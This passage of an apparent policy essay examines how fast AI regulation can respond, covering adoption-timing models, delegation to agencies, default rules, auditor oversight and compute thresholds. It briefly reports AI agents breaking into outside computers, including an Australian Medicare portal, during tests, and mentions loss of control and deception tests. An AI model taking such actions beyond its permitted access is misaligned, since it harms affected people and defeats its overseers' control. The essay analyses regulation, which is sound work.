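A faster legislature would not have helped in those 92 days either, because for most of them nobody in government knew anything had happened. A duty to report such incidents within days might have helped, if it had already been in force. Kapoor and colleagues would put more weight on resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Here that could mean finding and fixing the portal's flaw beforehand, which would also have stopped human attackers. This is a good answer, but only a partial one, because resilience has its own latency. Services Australia confirmed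 the flaw five days after OpenAI pointed it out.

### What does society gain by waiting?

A regulator that acts early may act on the wrong danger. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), written for The Regulatory Review by technology governance scholars Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, gives the example of early steam trains. Authorities worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen at speeds above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the danger of exploding boilers. If they had regulated quickly, they would presumably have limited speed and done nothing about boilers.

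Whether it is better to wait for more information depends on what society can undo in the meantime. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model of this choice. In the model, every sector of an economy uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. With probability *μ*, the new technology will turn out to have very harmful uses, an event the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate *λ*, so the average wait is *1/λ* years. The damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, because a more capable technology does more harm when misused.

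After a disaster, sectors switch back to the old technology if they can, but a sector is stuck with the new one with probability *η*. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to remove language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

Society learns from the absence of disasters. Each quiet year makes a disaster less likely, according to

*dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)*

If the probability starts at 20 per cent and the average wait is 20 years, it falls to about 13 per cent after ten quiet years and 8 per cent after twenty. A sector should switch once

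*this year's gain > μ · λ · η · (the loss if the sector is stuck)*

If every sector can switch back, *η* is zero and so is the right-hand side. Society should then use the new technology as soon as it is better than the old one, and the regulator can wait to see what goes wrong. If sectors may get stuck with the technology, society should delay using it while learning more, which is an argument for early restrictions when the harm is permanent.

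In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, half the sectors would be unable to switch back to the old technology, the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one. Full adoption should then take about 40 years. The table shows solutions to their condition for easier and harder cases, with everything else unchanged. It also includes a case they leave out, in which every sector can switch back but takes 80 months, the same length as the AI Act's delay.

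| After a disaster, a sector can switch back | Safest sectors should adopt in | Riskiest sectors should adopt in |
|---|---|---|
| Always, at once | Year 0 | Year 0 |
| 19 times out of 20, at once | Year 4 | Year 15 |
| Always, but after 80 months | Year 7 | Year 22 |
| Half of the time, at once | Year 18 | Year 43 |

Taking 80 months to stop a harm justifies more caution here than a one-in-twenty chance of never stopping it. So control latency matters even when the harm is reversible, but the relevant latency is the time needed to withdraw a technology that proves harmful. A legislature that takes years to write rules may be good enough if another body can order a recall within weeks.

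When the potential damages are large, a faster-improving technology should take longer to spread through the whole economy. If its growth advantage is 1.8 points instead of 0.6, full adoption takes almost 60 years, although the safest sectors should start sooner, in about year 9. Full adoption takes longer because the potential damage grows faster, and a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If a disaster would cost a sector less than the technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

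### How far does the model reach?

The numbers in the table are illustrative and shouldn't be used to work out an adoption date for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20 per cent by doubling experts' median estimate of existential risk from AI, to allow for lesser disasters. The technology in their model improves by only a few per cent a year, and the mathematics breaks down if it grows faster than the discount rate, which they set at 4 per cent.

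More importantly, the model assumes that society learns at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology. If some harms appear only in real use, a regulator that keeps a technology out of every school will never discover those harms to pupils. It would learn more from trials in a few places, and Acemoglu and Lensman name such experiments as a subject for future work.

Companies will not wait on their own, because they bear only part of the damage. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-written disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on the market by letting low-risk sectors decide for themselves and barring high-risk sectors from using the technology until a set date. They compare this with the AI Act's separate treatment of high-risk uses.

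A regulator can also treat the absence of bad news as reassuring only if bad news would reach it. The Australian government heard nothing about the Medicare breach from 19 June until 10 September 2026, and by the model's logic it should have been growing more confident during that time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a developer who learns privately about a technology's dangers while the regulator does not know what, or how fast, the developer is learning. As long as no disaster occurs, the developer may stay just optimistic enough to continue, even where a regulator with the same information would stop. A fixed cap on development prevents this, but in the worst case a tax on development does not, and the outcome can be arbitrarily bad.

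Koh and Sanguanmoo first assume that the regulator's beliefs never change. They treat this as an approximation of the short run, when companies learn and build faster than regulators can respond. Their result suggests that a slow regulator should set a firm limit in advance. If the regulator does learn, the limit should change with its own beliefs about safety.

### Reacting to chance

Slow procedures can also keep a regulator from reacting to noise, meaning random variation that carries no information about the underlying risk. Suppose AI systems cause an average of 20 reported incidents a month and nothing about them is changing. The monthly count still varies by chance. A regulator that wants to keep the count at 20 tightens the rules after a month with 23 incidents, by enough to prevent three a month, and loosens them in the same way after a month with fewer than 20.

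| Month | Luck | Incidents if the rules stay the same | Incidents if the regulator reacts every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 23 | 23 |
| 2 | −4 | 16 | 13 |
| 3 | +1 | 21 | 25 |
| 4 | +5 | 25 | 24 |
| 5 | −3 | 17 | 12 |
| 6 | −2 | 18 | 21 |

The reacting regulator doubles the variance of the count over a long period, because each month now contains its own random variation minus the previous month's. Correcting only a share *b* of each deviation multiplies the variance by *2/(2 − b)*, so a regulator that corrects a tenth of each deviation increases the variance by about 5 per cent.

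A regulator could instead change the rules once a year, in response to the year's average. That adds about 8 per cent to the variance, since random ups and downs mostly cancel out over twelve months. But a yearly average describes the situation about six months earlier, and a risk growing as fast as METR's time horizon would have roughly tripled since then.

Benchmarks are also noisy. The estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was so uncertain that chance would have partly determined whether a rule for models with horizons above 24 hours covered it. Even a precise score would not close the gap between models and products that Narayanan stresses in his slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

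But delay alone doesn't remove noise. If legislators draft a bill after one unlucky month and it takes effect four years later, they are still correcting for that month's luck. Delay helps only if they gather more evidence in the meantime, which a slow legislature may not do.

Averaging is also wrong for the first incident of its kind. Before June 2026, Australia had no normal rate of break-ins by AI agents, so the first one could not be dismissed as a random deviation from it. That single case showed that such a break-in was possible, and there was no need to wait for a year's worth of them to confirm it.

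### What does changing the rules cost?

Frequent rule changes are expensive for the companies that must comply. Suppose a company needs six months and €600,000 to adapt to a new rule. If the rule lasts five years, adapting costs €120,000 a year, and the company complies for nine-tenths of the time. If the rule changes every year, adapting costs €600,000 a year, and the company complies only half the time. Six months' notice would let it comply throughout, but would add six months to actuation. Small companies suffer most because they must spread the same cost over fewer sales.

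A slow procedure gives companies time to plan, and consultation gives officials a chance to learn that a draft rule is unworkable before anyone has paid to comply with it. These are the practical reasons for legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to know in advance what the law will require of them.

A slow regulator can still leave companies uncertain about when rules will apply. The EU postponed its first duties for high-risk AI shortly before they were due to take effect. Companies that had prepared on time had therefore spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that had ignored the deadline lost nothing. The delay gave both groups a reason to doubt the next deadline.

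Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, writing about the plan for this revision, were uneasy that both its supporters and its opponents were so sure of being right, because they think nobody knows the long-term effects of AI well enough for that. They reject the advice to wait until the problems are clear, because deciding not to act also shapes society. They also reject the idea that a government has only one chance to regulate AI, since it can change a rule once it knows more.

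They therefore want regulators to collect evidence throughout the life of a rule, adjust the rule in response, and keep improving how they learn. They concede that this is hard in practice. Agreement on a rule is often difficult to reach, so institutions tend to keep the rules they have, even when new evidence supports changing them.

The argument is persuasive for mistakes that a government can correct, but the number of corrections depends on control latency. A regulator that needs 80 months for each pass through the loop gets three passes in twenty years. If a harm is permanent, the regulator may get only one chance. Revisions also don't always reflect learning. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser themselves note that commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the EU's plan.

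### Which harms can wait for a slow regulator?

Whether a slow regulator is good enough depends on how fast a harm arrives, whether anyone can undo it, and how good the early evidence is. The answers differ even among harms from the same AI model. The table gives rough judgements for four cases.

| Harm | Arrival | Can anyone undo it? | Early evidence | Is a slow regulator good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
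| A CV-sorting system discriminates | As employers adopt it | Partly, by compensating applicants | Good, if auditors can test the system | Probably |
| Language models weaken pupils' learning | As schools adopt them | Perhaps not | Slow, since effects may take years to show | For small trials, but not for general use |
| Apps make intimate images without consent | Quickly, with no institution involved | No, because copies survive | Good | No |
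| Agents break into outside computers during tests | Within hours | Not if they take private data | Poor, since the developer may be the only one who knows | Only if a rule is already in force |

Waiting for better evidence makes sense only when that evidence could still change the decision. The evidence on the image apps was clear early, so the EU had reason to act quickly. It would have learned little by waiting, and there would have been more victims. The evidence on AI use in schools is poor but will improve, so a regulator gains by limiting use until trial results are available.

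Break-ins by AI agents are harder to regulate, because a regulator can neither wait for good evidence nor respond in time. Collingridge's dilemma is at its worst here, but a regulator can shorten the delay in hearing about failures without predicting what the next model will do. The Australian government waited 83 days for OpenAI's email, and a reporting deadline could cut that wait to a few days.

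## Can authority be delegated to bodies that act faster?

With a reporting deadline, a government can learn of a failure within days, but a legislature may need years to change the rules. One remedy is delegation, in which the legislature sets the aims once, in a statute, and gives another body the power to write or revise the details. In control terms, this moves the decision to a controller with a shorter cycle, because an agency that can change a threshold on its own does not have to wait for two chambers to agree on a bill.

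Delegating authority shortens the decision stage and perhaps some of actuation, but officials still have to notice the problem and companies still need time to comply. An agency may not even be faster than a legislature. The sixteen US federal rules that congressional auditors traced took four years on average, while the EU passed the AI Act in 39 months and amended it in eight. How much time delegation saves depends largely on what the agency is allowed to change and how many steps it must complete first.

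### What the European Commission can change by itself

The AI Act lets the European Commission amend parts of the law through delegated acts. The EU treaties allow this only for a law's "non-essential elements", so Parliament and the Council keep the main political choices. The Commission can add uses to the list of high-risk AI or remove them. It can also change the compute threshold for general-purpose models, which the legislators set at 10²⁵ training operations. Developers of models above that threshold have extra duties, such as testing for serious risks.

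To use these powers, the Commission drafts the change, consults experts from the member states and normally takes public comments for four weeks. Once it adopts the act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If neither objects, the change takes effect. At METR's current rate, AI time horizons grow by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six. Drafting and consultation could easily bring the total to eight months, which is how long the legislature needed for the Digital Omnibus. A delegated act is therefore much faster than contested legislation, but perhaps no faster than urgent legislation.

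The powers are also narrow. The Commission can add a high-risk use only in one of the eight areas the Act already lists, such as education and employment, and only if the new use is at least as risky as the existing ones. It cannot add to the list of banned practices, which is why the ban on "nudification" apps had to go through Parliament and the Council.

The Commission does not seem to have used either power so far. It has had little reason to extend the high-risk list, because the duties for listed uses do not apply until December 2027. The compute threshold matters more, since its duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission can also act faster than changing the threshold would allow, by designating a single model below it as posing systemic risk. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, and Parliament and the Council get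 no objection period.

### A code in place of standards

For general-purpose models, the EU delegated the details to a more informal group. The Act required a code of practice by 2 May 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and took comments from nearly a thousand participants. They began at the end of September 2024 and published the code on 10 July 2025, two months late. The work took a little over nine months, compared with 41 months for the first harmonised standard on high-risk AI.

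The code was probably quicker because it binds only those who agree to it. European standards bodies seek consensus among national delegations, whereas the experts could settle a dispute themselves, knowing that a company that disliked the result could decline to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards, although it gives companies less legal certainty.

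The Act also allowed the Commission to impose common rules itself if the experts had not finished the code by August 2025 or if the AI Office found it inadequate. That gave companies some reason to cooperate. But the Commission did not have to act, so a company that expected it to hesitate had less to fear from delay.

### What the US states delegated

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Its sponsors first wanted to delegate the power to update the law. Under the July 2025 version, the Attorney General could have changed the definition of a "large developer" through rulemaking, to keep the bill responsive to technological advances, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. By September legislators had narrowed the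 bill to answer its opponents. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, as a later Assembly analysis records.

The final law, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the Department of Technology to review three definitions every year, including that of a frontier model, but the department can only recommend changes to the Legislature. According to the California Assembly, an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state division update the bill's central definition starting in 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

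The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the state's register of agency reports (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). An ordinary bill that followed them could take effect in January 2028 at the earliest, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to speed it up. METR's time horizon would grow tenfold between those two dates. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that otherwise likes the law, warns in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that the law's fixed compute threshold will become a less accurate measure of the capability it was meant to capture.

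Under SB 53, the state receives information faster than the rules can be changed. Developers must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. The largest developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. State officials could therefore know for a year or more that a definition no longer fits before anyone can change it.

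Some of this is deliberate. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies. Companies design the safeguards because they have most of the expertise, and the government checks their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with mandatory disclosure because detailed rules cannot keep up with AI. A duty to disclose goes out of date more slowly than a detailed safety test. But disclosure improves only the observation stage, so the control loop stays open until somebody can act on what the companies disclose.

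New York delegated more through its RAISE Act, which gives the Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking and enforcement authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the department will hold the rulemaking power. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has used the power yet. New York agencies normally have to allow 60 days for public comment, so a simple rule might take a few months.

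Before legislators amended the Act, Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that it expanded executive power at the expense of legislative oversight. This is the usual democratic objection to delegation, since voters did not elect the officials who write the rules. The objection is strongest when a statute leaves officials to choose the aim. Much less is at stake when elected legislators have decided that the law should cover the most capable models and an office only adjusts the number that identifies them. Legislators can also limit the risk by keeping a veto, as the EU did.

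### When a US agency can act first and take comments later

US federal law already lets an agency act faster by skipping the usual notice and comment if it has "good cause", meaning that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency can then issue a rule that binds at once and take comments afterwards. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that, over eight years, agencies had published about 35 per cent of major rules without first proposing them. Agencies often invited comments on these rules later, but did not always respond to them.

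Good cause lets an agency skip procedural steps but gives it no new authority. On 5 November 2021 two agencies issued COVID-19 vaccination rules without prior comment, one for large employers and the other for health-care facilities that receive federal money. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked the employers' rule and allowed the health-care one. The justices decided that the workplace safety statute covered dangers of the job and not public health in general, whereas the health department could set conditions for the facilities it funded. An agency that wanted to issue emergency safety rules for AI models would also have to show that a statute authorized them. Congress has not passed a general statute on frontier AI, so the agency would have to rely on a law written for something else.

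Delegating authority to agencies has become riskier. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. A court could therefore strike down an AI rule that took an agency four years to write. But the Court accepted that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, for example to define a term, so a new AI statute could still expressly delegate the power to update a threshold.

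The executive branch has acted much faster than legislatures or ordinary rulemaking could, by avoiding rules altogether. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. But developers cannot comply in advance with requirements that officials invent during a negotiation, and legal scholars cited in the paper consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than rules made in the usual way.

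Secrecy has a similar drawback. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing AI models by its deadline of 1 August 2026 but would not disclose the contents. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government met its deadline with a good test or a useless one.

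Delegation once also protected policy from elections, because Congress gave some agencies independent heads whom a president could remove only for serious failings. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, notes that the Supreme Court has now let the president fire the heads of most of these agencies at will. A federal AI agency could therefore be quick and well staffed and still get a new target whenever the president wanted one. Its speed would make the swings in policy shorter and more frequent. Supporters of presidential control reply that voters can at least hold a president responsible, which they cannot do with an independent commissioner. This dispute is about who should choose the agency's target, and settling it either way would not make a slow agency better at reaching that target.

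### The proposals of late 2026

Several members of Congress now want to write new authority into law. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a plan Kornbluh attributes to Senator Mark Kelly, is the most explicit about speed. It would have the standards agency NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each level. This approach follows the Department of Energy's classification of nuclear hazards. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to test whether their safeguards were adequate.

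Six months is very fast for regulation, although METR's time horizon would roughly triple in that time. The deadline may be too ambitious. The EU gave its standards bodies 23 months, and they missed the deadline. Kelly's agencies would have the advantage of answering to one government, but they would have to agree on how to recognise loss of control, for which no established test exists. The framework includes no consequence for missing the deadline and no date for revising the levels. Without revisions, it would speed up the first pass through the loop but would not ensure that later ones were timely. The examiners might help more, because they would see a problem while a model was still in training.

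Kornbluh describes other plans. Under a bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, government-assigned testers would check models before release or broad internal use. Senator-elect Adam Hamilton has proposed an agency modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A draft Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would turn the states' framework for frontier models into national law, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

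All of these require Congress to pass a law, which is slow, before any faster body can start. A national law that replaced state laws could also remove regulators that act quickly. California, New York and Illinois all adopted frontier-AI laws within ten months of each other. In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Congress to set a minimum standard and let states go further. The argument for a single national rule is that companies would have to adapt only once.

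### Rules that take effect when an agency is late

An agency that misses a deadline often faces no penalty except a lawsuit. Congress tried a stronger method when it amended the hazardous waste law in 1984. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had been given eighteen months to write the main rules under the original 1976 law and was two years late.

The amendments set deadlines for the EPA to decide how companies must treat each hazardous waste before burying it, and specified what would happen if the agency missed them. Lawyers call such default rules "hammers".

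| Wastes | EPA's deadline | Default if the EPA set no standard |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Ban on land disposal |
| A list of other wastes that California already restricted | 8 July 1987 | Ban on land disposal |
| First third of the remaining listed wastes | 8 August 1988 | Landfill only at sites with stricter technical safeguards, and only if no practical treatment existed |
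| Second third | 8 June 1989 | Same |
| Last third, and anything left over | 8 May 1990 | Ban on land disposal |

The EPA issued a rule by each of these deadlines. In 1988 and 1989 it left some wastes without a standard, and the milder default applied to them until 1990. So a missing rule rarely triggered the full bans.

The usual explanation is that the default changed who gained from delay. Under the 1976 law, a company that expected a costly rule benefited from every month the EPA was late. Under the 1984 law, the company could not bury its waste at all if the EPA was late, so it had reason to supply data and help the agency finish. The default also meant that safety did not depend on the agency's speed. In control terms, the process moved to a safe state when the controller failed to respond, as a train's brakes engage when the driver lets go of the handle.

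Meeting the deadlines had drawbacks. A federal court struck down parts of the 1990 rule two years later because they let companies dilute some wastes instead of treating them. Although the rule was on time, the EPA postponed some of its requirements for up to two years because the country had too few treatment plants. The EPA also had an easier task than an AI regulator would, because it could base most standards on treatment methods that industry already used, such as incineration. A default cannot ensure that an agency finds a reliable test for deception in a language model by a given date.

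A default also lasts only until the legislature changes it. The EU accidentally created something like a default in the AI Act, whose high-risk duties were originally due to apply whether or not the technical standards were ready. Companies could press for faster standards or a later date. Parliament and the Council postponed the date, whereas Congress gave industry no such delay in the 1980s.

Kornbluh wants a federal AI law to include defaults of the same kind, along with firm deadlines and specific duties for the agency. A ban on releasing any new frontier model would be a powerful default, but so expensive that companies might reasonably expect Congress to cancel it. A milder default, closer to the restricted landfilling that the law allowed in 1988 and 1989, would permit release only after an independent tester had checked the model. Legislators would also have to write the default so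 that it did not go out of date, and a rule that requires testing before release is likely to last longer than one that specifies a particular test.

### A fast loop inside a slow one

Private auditors could check a developer every month, and the developer's own safety staff can act the same day they find a problem. Control engineers often combine fast and slow controllers in an arrangement called cascade control. In a chemical reactor, for example, a slow outer loop measures the mixture's temperature and sets a target temperature for the cooling jacket. A fast inner loop keeps the jacket at that target by adjusting a cooling-water valve. If the water pressure drops, the inner loop opens the valve further before the mixture warms.

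The inner loop has to be clearly faster than the outer one, usually by a factor of at least three to five. If their speeds are similar, the outer controller reacts to a deviation the inner one is still correcting, and the two corrections together overshoot. A regulator that revised its standards every year based on yearly audits would have this problem, because it would rewrite each version before learning how well it worked.

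The inner loop must also aim at the right target. Let *x* be the level of protection that safety requires, *s* the level that the standard requires, and *z* the level that a developer provides. The shortfall is

*x − z = (x − s) + (s − z)*

Auditors can reduce *s − z*, the distance between the standard and what the developer does, but only whoever writes the standard can reduce *x − s*. If the standard omits a danger, a developer can pass every monthly audit without addressing it.

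Suppose the required protection rises by one point a month. The regulator raises the standard at fixed intervals to the level that safety requires on that day, and developers follow the old standard until they have adapted to the new one. Their average shortfall is as follows.

| Regulator revises the standard | Developers adapt in 6 months | Developers adapt in 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| Every 24 months | 18 points | 13 points |
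| Every 12 months | 12 points | 7 points |

If auditors cut the adaptation time from six months to one, the shortfall falls by 5 points, no matter how often the regulator revises the standard. Even then, a two-year revision cycle leaves an average shortfall of 13 points.

A developer's own safety framework is the fastest inner loop, but the developer also chooses *s*. Under SB 53, large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, and publish their reasons for any material change. Illinois added independent audits in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026) writes that no other US jurisdiction requires them. Auditors check whether developers comply with their own policies, according to Fortune (2026). A developer that fails an audit can improve its conduct or weaken its policy. Publicity makes a weaker policy embarrassing,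 but an auditor who checks only compliance has no grounds to reject it.

Critics of the Illinois law disagree about what is missing. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* warns that audits without a trusted evaluation framework would be inconsistent or even meaningless. The coalition that wrote to the Senate opposes letting companies set their own rules and wants the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. The two groups want very different amounts of regulation, but both objections concern who sets *s* and how clearly.

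### California's plan for licensed auditors

In September 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on private AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety, and that its companion sets up a state register of auditors. A California Assembly analysis of one version of the legislation describes a commission that would write the assessment standards and could suspend or remove an auditor. The commission would be an outer loop acting on the auditors instead of on the developers.

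The same month, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting expert report appeared on 18 November, only two months later. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the report recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards and that independent verifiers test models throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would have to show that they could shut their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Kornbluh describes these verifiers as state-licensed auditors who would continuously oversee the largest developers.

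In principle, this plan meets both conditions for an inner loop. Continuous oversight is much faster than yearly legislation, and public officials would choose the target. The shutdown power would also let the state act before it had worked out a better rule. But these are recommendations, and California legislators have already removed audits from one bill under pressure. The plan also depends on the state revising its baseline standards more often than it has revised its definitions.

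Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised on the report, had proposed a similar division of labour with Jack Clark in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). In their scheme, governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators, and each AI company must hire one of these regulators. Competition should push the regulators to find cheaper and quicker methods, but it could also make them lenient, because the companies they supervise are their customers.

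*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested how serious misreporting by private auditors is and whether better rules can solve it. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution.

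The Beyer-Jacobs bill, under which the government assigns testers, is close to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat, while the White House accord with AI companies is closer to the one that failed. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary, the companies choose the auditors, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. But AI risk is harder to measure than pollution, so repeat checks might expose a lenient AI auditor less reliably than a lenient pollution auditor.

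Some technology executives would prefer a self-regulatory body. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress under a federal agency's supervision, and that courts have narrowly tied its legitimacy to that supervision. An AI equivalent would have no such agency supervising it.

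Whoever does the checking will need people who understand frontier models, and there are few of them. Kornbluh puts the budget of the federal AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. People who worked on *Trust but Verify* have since moved within this small field: one author to Anthropic, another to the Californian office that receives developers' incident reports, and an adviser to OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise but also make capture more likely, since an official may hesitate to offend a future employer. Some people distrust the independent evaluators for a different reason. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on several of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members helped build the field of AI safety.

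### Can agencies draft rules with AI?

Slow agencies could use AI to speed themselves up. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and had already used it on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and told staff the rules only had to be "good enough". In July 2025 the Washington Post described a government AI tool that had helped review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations in under two weeks, mainly to find sections to repeal. An employee said the tool had misread parts of the law.

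Neither report shows that AI has shortened the time from a proposal to a binding rule, and drafting is only part of that time. Comment periods, White House reviews and the 30-day wait can still take nine months, during which METR's time horizon grows almost sixfold. If a typical four-year rulemaking included a year of drafting and AI cut that to a month, the process would still take 37 months. At that rate, the time horizon would grow more than a thousandfold before the rule took effect.

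AI could also help officials sort comments and analyse evidence, which would save more time. But companies and campaigners can use the same models to write longer and more detailed comments, and the agency must answer every significant point. If a draft cites a study that does not exist, a court may send the rule back, and the agency will have to repeat the work. A drafting tool also cannot settle a political dispute like the one that delayed Colorado's law.

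## Can rules adjust without being rewritten?

Even a fast agency has to make a new decision each time the technology changes. An adaptive rule lets legislators make some of those decisions in advance, because it contains a procedure for changing itself, such as a trigger, an index or a scheduled review. If they specify what must happen once AI systems reach a certain level, the decision stage almost disappears from control latency, leaving only observation, actuation and effect. Compute thresholds badly need such a procedure because they have gone out of date within a few years.

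### How a compute threshold goes out of date

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ training operations and California's is 10²⁶. Both use training compute as a proxy for capability, which nobody can measure until a model exists. Caputo (2025) explains that this proxy is appealing because regulators can track who is acquiring the computing power for a large training run, and for years the size of the run roughly predicted what the model could do.

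The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1 in January 2025 that shows how the prediction fails. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each active parameter (a number the model uses to process a piece of text) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text:

*C ≈ 6ND*

R1 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens. That training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Yet R1 is clearly better at mathematics and programming than GPT-4, which OpenAI released 22 months earlier. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about six times as many. It was one of very few models above the EU's threshold when legislators agreed on it in December 2023.

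A sixfold reduction in training compute over 22 months means the compute needed halved every eight and a half months. If that pace had continued, training a model as good as R1 would now take about 5 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Two models are too few to estimate the pace reliably, but the compute needed is clearly falling.

Better algorithms and data explain part of the saving. R1 also relies on inference-time scaling, writing out long chains of reasoning before it answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. The gap may widen, because the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*).

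The same threshold also covers a growing number of models that are far from the frontier. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10²⁶. On that forecast, an AI Office that planned for a handful of models would have to supervise well over a hundred, and the threshold would still not automatically cover the next model like R1.

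### Reviews that never happened

The simplest remedy is to schedule regular reviews. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to amend its lists of high-risk uses and banned practices, and California reviews its definitions yearly. American presidents since Jimmy Carter have repeatedly ordered agencies to re-examine old rules.

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for evidence that such reviews take place. They collected 32 US programmes, mostly in environment, health and safety. To count as planned adaptation, a programme needed both a prior commitment to re-examine a rule and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review. Five qualified, one each for air quality, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition standards and animal nutrition standards.

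McCray and colleagues excluded more than half of the 32 programmes because they could not confirm that anything substantial had happened. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other programmes produced knowledge that nobody used. For example, the highway safety agency published a series of studies on the effects of its old rules, but its staff could not name a rule that had changed as a result.

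The survey was informal and relied partly on asking officials and lawyers for examples, so five out of 32 does not give a success rate for scheduled reviews in general. The true record may be worse, because people asked for examples probably remember the programmes that worked.

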